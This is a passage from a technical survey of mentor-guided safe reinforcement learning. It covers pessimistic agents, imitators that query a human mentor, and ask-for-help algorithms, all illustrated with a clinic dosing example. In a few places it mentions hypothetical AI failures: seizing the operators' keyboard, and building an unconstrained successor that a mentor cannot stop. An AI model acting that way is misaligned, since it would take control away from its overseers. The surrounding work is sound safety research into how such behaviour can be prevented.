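| N is excellent | 80% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| A disappoints | 16% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| N kills | 4% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the agent needs only the first two models, which together have a weight of 96%. In these models, N is worth at least 0.75, U is worth 0.70 and A is worth at least 0.60, so the agent gives the patient N, although it considers a fatal outcome 4% likely. With β = 0.97, it must include the third model, which lowers the worst value of N to 0, so it chooses U.

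The cautious agent then decides whether to query. Suppose it is sure that the clinician gives U to 90% of patients and A to 10%. If it draws "N is excellent" or "N kills", the clinician's policy is worth 0.71, which is 0.01 above Y, so the agent queries if Z is below 0.01. This happens in 0.5% of cases if Z is spread evenly between 0 and 2, as Cohen and Hutter suggest. If the agent draws "A disappoints", the clinician's policy is worth only 0.69 and it does not query. Altogether it queries for about one patient in 240. If the clinician gives that patient A, the agent learns about A, and good results lower the weight of "A disappoints".

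The random number can be arbitrarily small, so the agent sometimes queries the mentor even when the mentor's apparent advantage is slight. It can also exceed 1, so the agent sometimes acts alone even when the mentor looks far better.

Cohen and Hutter call the case Y = 0 the *zero condition*. Every policy then has a value of 0 in at least one of the chosen models, so the agent always defers to the mentor.

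β must be below 1 because an agent that took every model into account would include one in which all rewards stop now, whatever it does. With a rich set of models, it would find the zero condition at every step and never act for itself. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, which found that extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good.

### Four different promises

One could describe four of the paper's results as "no worse than the mentor", but they promise different things.

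| Result | What it promises | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Corollary 6 | In the limit, the agent's own policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's | Any loss before then |
| Corollary 7 | The probability of a query falls to zero | Any number of queries before then, and perhaps endlessly many in total |
| Theorem 11 | With high probability, the agent never causes a given event for the first time | The same event after the mentor has caused it |
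| Corollary 12 | As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take | Actions that the mentor takes very rarely |

The first two results concern performance and hold for every β between 0 and 1. An agent with β = 0.5 will eventually match its mentor, but it may do something disastrous before then. Corollary 6 would still hold, because it compares the two policies from the history the agent has actually produced. The other two results concern safety and are useful only when β is very close to 1.

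Corollary 7 also doesn't guarantee that the queries ever stop, because their probability can fall to zero too slowly. If it were 1/t at step t, for example, the expected number of queries would be about 14 after a million steps and 21 after a billion, and it would keep growing. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah therefore overstated the result when he summarised it as a finite number of queries, in a comment on the forum post in which Cohen introduced the agent.

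Corollary 12 follows from Theorem 11 when the event is "taking an action that the mentor has no chance of taking here". The mentor by definition never causes this event, and by Theorem 11 the agent probably won't cause it first, so it probably never happens. But the corollary covers only actions the mentor has no chance of taking, and a human mentor may have some tiny chance of doing almost anything. A clinician who might pick up the wrong vial once in a million times has a positive probability of giving N, so Corollary 12 does not rule N out.

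### How the agent catches up

The performance results rest on two facts. First, as evidence accumulates, each world-model either comes to agree with the true world about the results of the agent's actual behavior, or its weight falls to zero. Second, as Cohen and Hutter prove, the highest-weighted models, which the agent uses, all eventually agree with the truth in this sense. The worst case over these models is then nearly accurate, at least for actions the agent keeps taking, but it can remain far too pessimistic about actions that neither the agent nor the mentor ever takes.

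The agent also can't go on ignoring a better mentor. Suppose that following the mentor would be clearly better infinitely often. Then the sampled comparison keeps producing queries, and the agent learns what the mentor's actions lead to over the next step, then over the next two steps, and so on. Once its models agree about the next k steps, the pessimistic values reflect any advantage the mentor has within those steps, and the agent would already have chosen it. The remaining advantage must lie more than k steps ahead. Since k can grow without limit and distant rewards count for less and less, this advantage shrinks to zero, which contradicts the assumption that following the mentor stays clearly better.

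This argument does not establish how long it takes. Cohen and Hutter write that no finite performance bounds were known for agents in general environments, apart from bounds on prediction error. They also note that regret bounds, which limit the total shortfall at every finite time, are impossible in general because such environments may contain traps.

### A model in which reward stops for ever

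Theorem 11, the main safety result, depends on one particular world-model. Let μ be the true world and E an event that nobody wants. The model μ_E behaves exactly like μ until E happens, after which every reward is zero. Before E happens, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent sees, so the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value, which Cohen and Hutter call c_E.

Suppose that μ_E is among the models the agent has taken from the top. Any plan whose next action causes E has a value of 0 in μ_E, and therefore a pessimistic value of 0. If some other plan has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If no plan does, the zero condition holds and the mentor acts. The agent does not cause E in either case.

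It remains to make sure that μ_E stays among those models. The weights of all the models that the agent leaves out add up to less than 1 − β, so it cannot leave out a model that weighs more than that. The danger is that misleading evidence drives down the weight of μ, and the weight of μ_E with it. Cohen and Hutter use a standard inequality for fair games. A gambler can't expect to profit from a fair bet, however cleverly he chooses the moment to stop, and for the same reason the weight of the true model is unlikely ever to fall very far. The probability that it ever drops to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. Combining the two steps gives

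Pr( the agent never causes E for the first time ) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

The probability covers the agent's entire lifetime, however long it runs.

### Five parts in a billion

The bound is demanding even for a simple event. Suppose that the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description, and that adding "and after E all rewards are zero" takes 20 bits. Then c_E = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Let the true world start with half the total weight, so that w(μ) = 0.5. For a failure probability of at most 1%:

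- with probability at least 99%, the weight of μ stays above 0.5/100 = 0.005;
- as long as E hasn't happened, the weight of μ_E is then above 0.005 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹;
- the agent is sure to include μ_E if 1 − β is no larger than that.

So β must be about 0.999999995, and the agent must plan for possibilities that it considers as unlikely as five in a billion. With β = 0.99, the formula gives about −21,000, which guarantees nothing.

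Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. Each further bit halves both c_E and the permitted 1 − β. An event that takes 1,000 bits to describe would need a 1 − β of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰⁴.

More data does not help much. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could take the first N actions, so that the agent begins with a well-informed belief and a large w(μ). But w(μ) is already 0.5 here and can't exceed 1, so this could relax the requirement by a factor of two at most. The ratio c_E doesn't change, because observations made before E happens fit μ and μ_E equally well.

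However, a single setting of β protects against many events at once. In the proof, the guarantee fails only if the weight of μ falls too low. If the weight stays high enough for an event with c_E = 2⁻²⁰, it is also high enough for every event with a larger c_E. Designers therefore need an upper limit on how complicated a disaster can be to describe, relative to the agent's prior, rather than a list of disasters.

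In the forum post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen writes that it isn't clear to him how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could confidently call safe. His intuition, which is not a theorem, is that much lower values of β would stop the agent from seizing the keyboard, because the model in which reward depends on the operators' satisfaction should have a substantial weight anyway. Shah's comment on the post compares the method with penalties on an agent's impact. Neither method requires knowing what people value, and he thinks it is unclear whether either can be made strict enough to rule out every catastrophe and still leave a useful agent. He adds that a very pessimistic agent may always defer to the mentor. Corollary 7 rules this out in the limit, but it allows an agent to defer at nearly every step for longer than anyone would want to run it.

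### An event is a history and a choice

Cohen and Hutter define an event as a set of histories that each end with an action the agent has just chosen, so whether an event happens is settled before the world responds. For example, "the agent gives dose N" is an event, but "the patient dies of it" is not.

An event can therefore be a risky choice but not its chance outcome. In the clinic, "the agent gives A" is an event, and it has a precedent once the clinician has given A. Theorem 11 then gives no further guarantee about it, and whether the agent gives A to too many patients becomes a question about average reward.

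One can also define the event as "the last patient suffered a grave harm, and the agent is now choosing a dose for the next one". Every choice at that moment belongs to the event. The first time it occurs, all plans have a pessimistic value of 0 and the agent calls the clinician. So for chance outcomes, the theorem provides a handover straight after the first harm if β is high enough, but it does not prevent that harm.

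The guarantee is harder to apply to delayed consequences. The forum post about Cohen and Hutter's agent notes that "an action that will eventually cause E, with probability at least p" is itself an event that happens as soon as the agent acts, so the theorem applies to it in principle. But to recognise such an action, a program has to predict what the world will do, which may take far more computing time than recognising E once it has happened. The event may then fall outside the class that the theorem covers.

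The definition also doesn't distinguish bad novelty from any other kind. For example, "the agent takes its millionth action" describes an event that has never happened before, and the description is short, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent defers to the mentor at that step even though nothing is wrong.

Cohen and Hutter call a related result "change is useless". With the same probability as in Theorem 11, no plan has a positive pessimistic value after it first causes E. The agent therefore has no reason to work towards E as a means to something else, even in the distant future.

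### The mentor who flips a coin

Even if a very pessimistic agent does nothing without a precedent, it need not become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter found a counterexample in which the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. Theorem 15 states that the agent's long-run share of heads is greater than one half, whatever the value of β.

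The reason is the performance guarantee, which requires the agent's value to be at least 3/4, or very nearly, at *every* late step, including those at which it chooses tails. If it chose tails now and alternated from then on, its value at this step would be 1/2 + (1/2) · γ/(1 + γ), which is 0.737 for γ = 0.9. To make up the difference, it has to choose heads more often than tails soon afterwards. The same is true after every such choice of tails, so the share of heads stays above one half by a fixed margin.

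Cohen and Hutter add an observer who watches the actions and asks whether the coin is fair or slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor tossed every time, the observer would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99% certain of a bias. With the agent, this happens with probability 1, if the bias the observer tests for is small enough.

This is compatible with Theorem 11, even though E is easy to check and has no precedent. Together, the two theorems imply that, when β is close enough to 1, the mentor probably makes the toss that finally convinces the observer. The agent's own choices bring the record to within one heads of E but don't complete it. Eventually the agent queries the mentor there, and the mentor, tossing a fair coin as always, gets heads. Theorem 11 allows the mentor to take this last step, but under the mentor alone the record would hardly ever have come so close to E.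 Corollary 12 doesn't prevent this either, because it covers only one action at a time, and the mentor often chooses heads.

The departure is harmless here, and even welcome, because the agent has noticed that heads gives more reward. Cohen and Hutter offer this as a reason to prefer pessimism to imitating the mentor. To judge how much an agent with β = 0.99 might outperform a human, they suggest asking how often people miss patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real. They tentatively answer "very often", but they have no experiment to support this.

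### What the theorems take for granted

**The true world is among the models.** If μ has a weight of zero, the proofs of the performance results and the safety theorem no longer apply. Cohen and Hutter note that this assumption would be innocuous if the list contained every world-model that a computer program can approximate from below. For Theorem 11, however, they include only the worlds that a program can simulate within fixed limits on computing time and memory, so the real world would have to be one of these. The performance results also require the mentor's true policy to be among the mentor-models.

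**A program can check for the event within the computational limits.** The model μ_E simulates the world and checks for E at every step, and it must do both within the limits. If the limit is polynomial time, any event that a program can recognise in polynomial time qualifies.

**Real rewards never reach zero.** The agent must believe that a zero reward is possible, because the argument about μ_E depends on it. But its operators must always give at least some small fixed reward, so that the zero condition holds only finitely often. The clinic as described breaks this rule because a grave harm counts as 0, when it would have to count as, say, 0.01. According to the forum post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, breaking this rule would invalidate only the performance results, not the safety ones.

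Theorem 11 covers what the agent does, and its protection depends on the mentor avoiding the event. If the clinician gives N by mistake and the patient's reward is positive, that reward immediately refutes the model in which N ends all reward, and the agent is then free to consider N.

**The analysis assumes that computing power is no obstacle.** Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that comes within a chosen margin of the ideal agent. It looks ahead until discounting makes later rewards negligible, and goes through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards of that length. With γ = 0.99 and a margin of 0.01, it looks 459 steps ahead. Even with three actions, two possible rewards and a single observation, it must consider more than 10³⁵⁰ sequences for one decision.

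### A later agent with finite bounds

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a simpler design than Cohen's 2020 work. The agent maximises its expected reward under its beliefs, rather than its worst-case reward over a set of models. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as −L, where L is a large number set by the designer. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain from a novel action and a great deal to lose. It hands over to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. It also occasionally follows a randomly chosen mentor to learn, but does so less and less often.

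Over T steps, the number of steps on which this agent is significantly worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). Ebtekar and Cohen explain why such a convergence rate could not be proved in 2020. An agent's confidence that *all* future rewards will be good can grow more slowly than any computable function. The new proof needs only confidence about the near future, which grows much sooner.

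The safety result now holds with certainty instead of high probability, and its condition no longer depends on the weight of the true world. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E and C is a fixed constant, the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so.

The bounds are similarly large, though. For an event of 20 bits, L must be at least about a million, even if C is zero. With γ = 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 for the true world, the bound on the expected number of safety handovers is then about 7 million. The performance bound grows with the square of L. With a single mentor, it exceeds the largest possible shortfall, and so guarantees nothing, until the agent has taken about 10³⁹ steps. The agent might do much better than these upper limits, but nobody has tested it. Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether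 the balance between caution and performance suits real tasks.

They acknowledge other limits. The agent is not computable. It treats good novelty like bad, so it may never achieve anything that is beyond all its mentors. The guarantee requires that mentors never cause the bad event, even when they take over partway through something another policy started. The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who takes over the original agent may be unable to stop it.

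### When the belief is only approximate

Building such an agent requires replacing its ideal belief with something a computer can calculate. Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), identifies a need for more efficient ways of measuring uncertainty. He developed one, a faster version of a statistical method called Gaussian process regression. Its computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of data points, while the standard method's grows with the cube of that number. In the forum post about his and Hutter's agent, Cohen also suggests replacing the minimum over world-models with an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits the past but predicts a bad outcome for the agent's plan. The critic in ATAC has a similar role in offline learning.

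The guarantees may not hold after such replacements. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies a learned predictor whose average error is small on its training data. The errors can be concentrated in worlds to which the prior gives little weight, or after actions that are rare in the training data, and an agent that plans with the predictor tends to seek out situations where the predictor is too optimistic. The two kinds of rarity can multiply. If a world has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000 and the training policy takes the crucial action 1 time in 100, an error there can count up to 100,000 times as much in use as in training.

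This is awkward for Theorem 11, which depends on models with tiny weights such as μ_E. A predictor could omit them almost completely without noticeably losing accuracy in training. Suwandi works out how accurate an approximation has to be for a Golden Handcuffs agent to defer to the mentor at the same moments as the ideal one. He also gives a counterexample showing that even if the two agents defer at the same moments, the approximate agent may not avoid an event that the ideal agent avoids.

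## Holding the risk of catastrophe to the mentor's

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem stops protecting against an event once the mentor has caused it, so if the clinician makes a mistake once, the agent could repeat it many times. A stricter guarantee makes a disaster about as unlikely when the agent acts as when the mentor does. Researchers have proved such guarantees for an agent that imitates its mentor and for one that asks about unfamiliar cases.

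### An imitator that holds back when its models disagree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) describe an agent, the *imitator*, that uses no rewards and only tries to choose each action as often as the mentor would. This is difficult because one wrong action can lead to a situation that the mentor would never have been in and about which the imitator has learned nothing. Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts from time to time, so a learner could recover from its mistakes. Cohen and colleagues assume no restarts and no separate training period. They allow both the mentor and the environment to act at random and to depend on everything that has happened so far.

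The imitator doesn't need to predict the world, so it keeps only a list of mentor-models, each with a weight. It updates the weights only when the mentor acts. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the mentor-models by weight. A model belongs to the *top set* if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The designer chooses α, which is a small number.
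2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action, and it takes the action with that probability.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, it queries the mentor.

Suppose that an imitator in the clinic has three mentor-models left and that the first is correct.

| Mentor-model | Weight | Dose U | Dose A | Dose N |
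|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (correct) | 70% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Second | 25% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Third | 5% | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Lowest probability | | 80% | 10% | 0% |

With α = 0.02, all three models are in the top set. The imitator gives U to 80% of patients and A to 10%, and it refers the remaining 10% to the clinician, who gives U to nine in ten of them. Altogether, 89% of patients receive U, 11% receive A and nobody receives N.

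Dose A is slightly more common than under the clinician, but there is a limit to this excess. If the correct model is in the top set, the imitator's own probability for an action can't be higher than the mentor's, and the queries add θ times the mentor's probability. So at every step

Pr(action a, with the imitator) ≤ (1 + θ) · Pr(action a, with the mentor).

Since θ is at most 1, no action becomes more than twice as likely. This bound covers the clinician who gives N by mistake one time in a million, a case Cohen and Hutter's corollary leaves out. With the imitator, the chance of N is at most two in a million for each patient, or 2% over 10,000 patients, compared with 1% for the clinician alone.

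### From single actions to whole courses of events

All this depends on the correct model staying in the top set. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that it ever leaves is at most α/w, where w is its prior weight. They therefore advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. They also bound the queries:

E[ θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + … ] ≤ s, where s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

and |A| is the number of actions. The imitator may go on querying for ever, but less and less often. Over t steps, the expected number of queries is at most (s·t²)^(1/3), which grows more slowly than t. For the pessimistic agent, Cohen and Hutter could prove only that the probability of a query falls to zero eventually.

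The main result concerns an arbitrary event B within the first t steps. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's events, B can include the world's response, so "a patient suffers a grave harm" qualifies. Let P be the probability of B if the mentor takes every action. Let p be the probability that B happens with the imitator while the correct model stays in the top set. The proof multiplies the factors (1 + θ) over all t steps and uses the limit on queries to show that

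P ≥ p · exp( −(s·t²/p)^(1/3) ).

So if P is small enough, p must be small too. In the paper's words, the imitator preserves unlikeliness.

P may have to be extremely small for the guarantee to be useful. An excess of 10% per step compounds, so the event "the next 100 patients all receive A" would be about 14,000 times as likely with the imitator in the table as with the clinician, though still almost impossible. The theorem has to allow for the worst such case. With three doses, w = 0.5 and α = 0.005, s is about 1.4 billion. To guarantee that p is at most 1% over 10,000 patients, the clinician's own probability of the event would then have to be below about 10 to the power of minus one million. Assuming only that each step can at most double the probability gives a better limit here, about 10⁻³⁰¹², but it is no more useful. In practice, the limit on single actions is far more informative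 than the limit on whole courses of events.

Cohen and colleagues also tested the imitator on an invented travel agency. The mentor recommends restaurants to three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions each time, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants a "yes" to each question with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 3¹² = 531,441 possible mentors. A client quits on seeing strong statistical evidence that the recommendations come from the wrong probabilities. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which call for a recommendation, the imitator queried the mentor about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. With α = 10⁻¹⁴ and equal prior weights, the theorem limits the sum of the cubed query probabilities only to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the imitator queried far less than the bound allows. But the example is small, and the list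 of models contained the true mentor by construction.

Cohen and colleagues name that last condition as a main weakness, since no computer model of a person will be exactly right. Another is that the designer has to estimate w to choose α. A low w is also a problem, because s grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w. As with the pessimistic agent, letting the mentor act first usually raises the weight of the correct model, unless most of the models behave almost identically during that time.

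The event bound has one more condition, which the paper calls *fairness*. The mentor and the environment must not react to whether the imitator or the mentor chose an action. A patient who skips a dose because a program prescribed it would break this condition, and so would a clinician who grows careless because the program handles most cases.

### Why the total risk has to vanish

Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, compare risks more directly. At each step t, their agent sees an input xₜ, such as a patient's measurements. It either chooses an action yₜ or queries the mentor and does what the mentor would do. The *payoff* μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of getting through this step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through all T steps is therefore the product of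 the payoffs, and the regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's:

R_T = ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, π_m(xₜ)) − ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ),

where π_m(x) is the action that the mentor takes for input x. Both products use the inputs that the agent actually meets. The agent never observes a payoff, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

For such an agent, an *average* risk per step that falls to zero is too weak a goal. The table shows the difference in numbers, assuming a mentor who never causes a catastrophe and an agent that adds a small risk at every step.

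| Agent's risk per step | Chance of getting through 10,000 steps | Chance of getting through 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | About 10⁻⁴⁴ | About 10⁻⁴³⁵ |
| 1/T | 37% | 37% |
| 1/T^1.5 | 99% | 99.9% |

The risk per step falls to zero in every row, but the agent becomes as safe as the mentor only in the last row. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total regret to approach zero as T grows. This means that a designer who plans a longer run can choose settings that lower the total risk over the whole run, though the danger already incurred doesn't shrink during a run.

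The guarantee limits the agent's risk of catastrophe only relative to the mentor's, so it offers little protection if the mentor is unsafe. Suppose the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with each patient. Over 100,000 patients, the mentor has about a 0.005% chance of avoiding one. Even an agent that is certain to cause a catastrophe would therefore have a regret of at most 0.005% against this mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use the system.

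### Learning from similar cases

An agent that rarely asks has to apply old answers to new inputs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell make this possible by assuming *local generalization*. For any two inputs x and x′,

| μₜ(x, π_m(x)) − μₜ(x, π_m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. For the patient x, the inequality compares the clinician's own choice with the dose that she gave to another patient, x′. The more alike the two patients are, the less the risk can differ. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to tell how far a new input is from those it has asked about.

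Whether the assumption holds depends on how similarity is measured. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, comparing spots by size alone would violate the assumption, and a suitable measure would have to place the two spots far apart.

### Why similarity is not enough

Local generalization alone does not solve the problem. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the share of steps on which an agent queries the mentor falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the maximum. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid. This holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

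The proof uses two actions and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a range it divides into f equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges to L/(2f) in the middle. Because the risk is zero at the edges, either action can be the safe one in any section without violating local generalization, and a query in one section gives no information about the others.

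The number of sections f has to be much larger than the number of queries but much smaller than T. Most sections then never receive a query, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds a risk of L/(4f) on average, and there are about T/2 of them, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly e^(−LT/(8f)). With L = 1, a million steps and 1,000 queries, f can be about 31,600, and the agent avoids catastrophe with a probability of about 2%. With 100 million steps and 10,000 queries, f can be a million, and the probability drops to about 4 in a million.

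In this construction, the mentor's policy switches between the two actions more and more often as T grows. The remedy is to add the assumption that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Local generalization is still needed, however. Suppose that the mentor takes a special action only within one narrow range of inputs, and that failing to take it there even once is fatal. Such policies are very simple, yet Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that an agent whose share of queries falls to zero will almost certainly make this mistake before it has found the range.

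### When regret and queries both fall

Their positive result therefore combines local generalization with a learnable class of policies. They measure how hard a class is to learn in one of two ways:

- The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the inputs can force on the best possible learner. If it is finite, the guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs.
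- The *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs to which the policies in the class can assign the two actions in every possible combination. If it is finite, the inputs must also be *smooth*, which means that no small region of inputs is much more likely than it would be under a uniform distribution.

The Littlestone dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension. For policies of the form "give A to everyone above a certain weight", the VC dimension is only 1, because no such policy gives A to a lighter patient and U to a heavier one. The Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep sending patients whose weight is in the middle of the range that is still undecided, and the learner can be wrong each time. Smoothness prevents the adversary from choosing weights so precisely.

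The algorithm uses Hedge, a standard learning method that keeps a weight on each of many candidate policies. At each step, it works as follows:

1. With a small fixed probability, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise it picks a candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and notes the action that this candidate proposes.
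3. If it has a stored input close to the present one for which the mentor took the proposed action, it takes that action. If not, it queries the mentor and stores the answer.

The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the largest risk a single mistake can carry. Leaving out constants and logarithms, if n numbers describe each input, the agent makes about T^(1/(2n+1)) mistakes, each with a risk of at most L·T^(−2/(2n+1)). The regret is therefore at most about L·T^(−1/(2n+1)), which falls to zero as T grows. A longer run contains more mistakes, but each is less dangerous because the agent copies answers only from closer cases.

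In the clinic, step 3 means the agent never gives N unless the clinician has given it to a similar patient. This holds with certainty, whatever the candidates propose.

### The price in queries

Plaut and colleagues later showed that any method that learns to predict the mentor from few queries can replace Hedge, and they extended the result to total reward in environments with irreversible actions. Their version needs fewer queries but has a slightly weaker safety bound. The table gives the rates for a million steps, again without constants and logarithms. The extra risk is summed over all steps and is never smaller than the regret.

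| Numbers describing each input | Share of queries, 2024 algorithm | Total extra risk, 2024 algorithm | Share of queries, 2025 algorithm | Total extra risk, 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% | 53% | 53% |

With ten measurements per patient, the agent would still ask about more than half of its cases after a million. The later algorithm would need about 10⁴⁴ steps to bring the share down to 1%. The numbers are this large because the agent has to collect answers from all over the space of possible inputs, and the number of distinct neighbourhoods in that space grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They suggest that starting from an existing data set could greatly reduce the number of queries. A clinic's log of 10,000 patients would be such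 a data set, though it doesn't record what the clinician would have done for patients unlike those she has seen.

A third algorithm, for inputs described by a single number, has a guarantee with explicit constants. It divides the range into small intervals, asks the mentor once in each and reuses the answer for other inputs in that interval. When it has used an interval often enough, it splits the interval in half and asks again. Suppose that body weight, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, determines the dose, that the clinician switches doses at one threshold and that L = 1. For a million patients, the proof guarantees a regret of at most 1% with at most 100,000 queries, or 10% of cases. For 100 million patients, the same regret takes at most a million queries, or 1% of cases. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the patients, although policies with one threshold have an infinite Littlestone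 dimension.

### Disagreement or distance

The two approaches rely on different kinds of knowledge.

| | Querying imitator (Cohen and colleagues) | Asking about unfamiliar inputs (Plaut, Zhu and Russell) |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer supplies | A weighted list of mentor-models that includes the true one | A class of policies that includes the mentor's, and a measure of distance |
| The mentor | May act at random and may depend on the whole past | Takes one fixed action for each input |
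| When the agent queries | When plausible models disagree | When it has no similar case that supports the proposed action, and occasionally at random |
| What it compares | The probability of any event, against a run by the mentor alone | The chance of avoiding catastrophe, on the inputs the agent meets |

A clinician who gives A to one patient in ten at random fits the imitator's assumptions but not those of Plaut, Zhu and Russell. Their agent could learn from her only if something in the patients' descriptions determined her choice. If she chose the dose by how sturdy a patient looked and nobody recorded that, two patients with identical records could receive different doses, and no policy in the class would match her.

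Each agent can also be wrongly confident. The imitator acts alone if all its plausible mentor-models agree, even if they are all wrong. The other agent acts alone if a new patient looks like an earlier one, even if the two differ in something unmeasured, such as kidney function. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm effectively needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that building one is a major unsolved problem.

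Neither approach is ready for use. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues propose the imitator as the trusted policy that a reward-seeking agent should stay close to. They say they cannot yet test the proposal because exact computation is intractable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoided Bayesian models for the same reason, but think it is too early to give up on them as an alternative to local generalization. Their own method also takes a lot of computation, because it has to build and search a large set of candidate policies.

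### When the mentor is slow or absent

Both sets of theorems assume that the mentor answers every query before anything else happens. This is reasonable for a doctor choosing tomorrow's dose, but less so for a backup driver who has half a second to take over. The imitator sets aside part of its probability for queries, and it has no fallback action if nobody answers.

A limit on the number of answers is easier to handle. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that their agent can stop asking once it reaches a fixed cap and its regret will still fall to zero as T grows. If the agent expects to query in 1% of steps and the cap is 10%, the chance of reaching the cap is at most 10%, so the cap adds at most 0.1 to the expected regret. In longer runs, both the cap, as a share of all steps, and the added regret shrink. But the result only covers a limit on the total number of queries in a run, so it doesn't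 help if the mentor is away when a dangerous case comes up.

The timing of queries matters to the mentor as well. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ryan Hoque and others, which noted that people often prefer a few questions in a row to the same number spread over a long time. In Hoque's method, the imitator starts asking when its estimated error is high and continues until the error falls below a second, lower threshold, so it interrupts the mentor less often, though it asks more questions in total.

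Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without a mentor might learn from experiences that were bad but not catastrophic, as a person becomes more careful about food after food poisoning. Their current model can't represent this because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

### What experiments have tested

Experiments with simpler agents suggest that asking for help works, but they provide little evidence about catastrophe because the environment restarted after a failure in all of them. Cohen and colleagues list several in which an imitator asked for help when it expected to make an error or when a group of learned imitators disagreed. Checking for disagreement is similar to comparing the models in the top set but takes less computation. The imitators learned from fewer answers and became more robust.

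*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested the idea on the video game CoinRun. The researchers trained an agent on one version of the game and ran it on another, where they expected it to pursue the wrong goal. The mentor was an expert agent trained on the second version. The first agent asked for help when its highest action probability was unusually low compared with the values seen in training, for example below the 20th percentile. Over 1,000 game levels, it always did better with this rule than without help, even when it asked very rarely.

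This rule relies on the agent's own confidence, so it can't help when the agent is sure of the wrong action. This matters less in a game, where one can measure the average score over many attempts, than in a setting where a single confident mistake can't be undone.

*YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for deciding when to hand over to an expert, subtracts a penalty for the expert's help from the reward to give a single score. Plaut and colleagues keep regret and queries separate because they see no clear way to weigh one against the other. The benchmark also makes the designer's problem more realistic, because the program must learn when to hand over without access to the expert or the test tasks. It therefore needs a way to predict how well its rule will work in testing. The designer of either theoretical agent faces the same difficulty, since the right α depends on an unknown weight and the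 right distance depends on how the danger varies from case to case.

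## Average performance and rare harm

Giving dose A to every patient in the clinic raises the expected return by 0.089 but also raises the rate of grave harm from 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 1,000. The change satisfies every guarantee about expected return. It does so even if the user permits no shortfall, because the new return is above the baseline's, and no other policy that the log covers has a higher expected return.

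The papers that offer these guarantees don't claim otherwise. Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning an overloaded term. It can refer to uncertainty about the environment, randomness in outcomes, people's ability to interrupt the program, or exploration in dangerous places. SPIBB deals only with uncertainty about the environment. The harm from dose A is due to random outcomes, so 1 patient in 1,000 would still suffer it even if the clinic knew everything about the dose.

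### How much harm a return can hide

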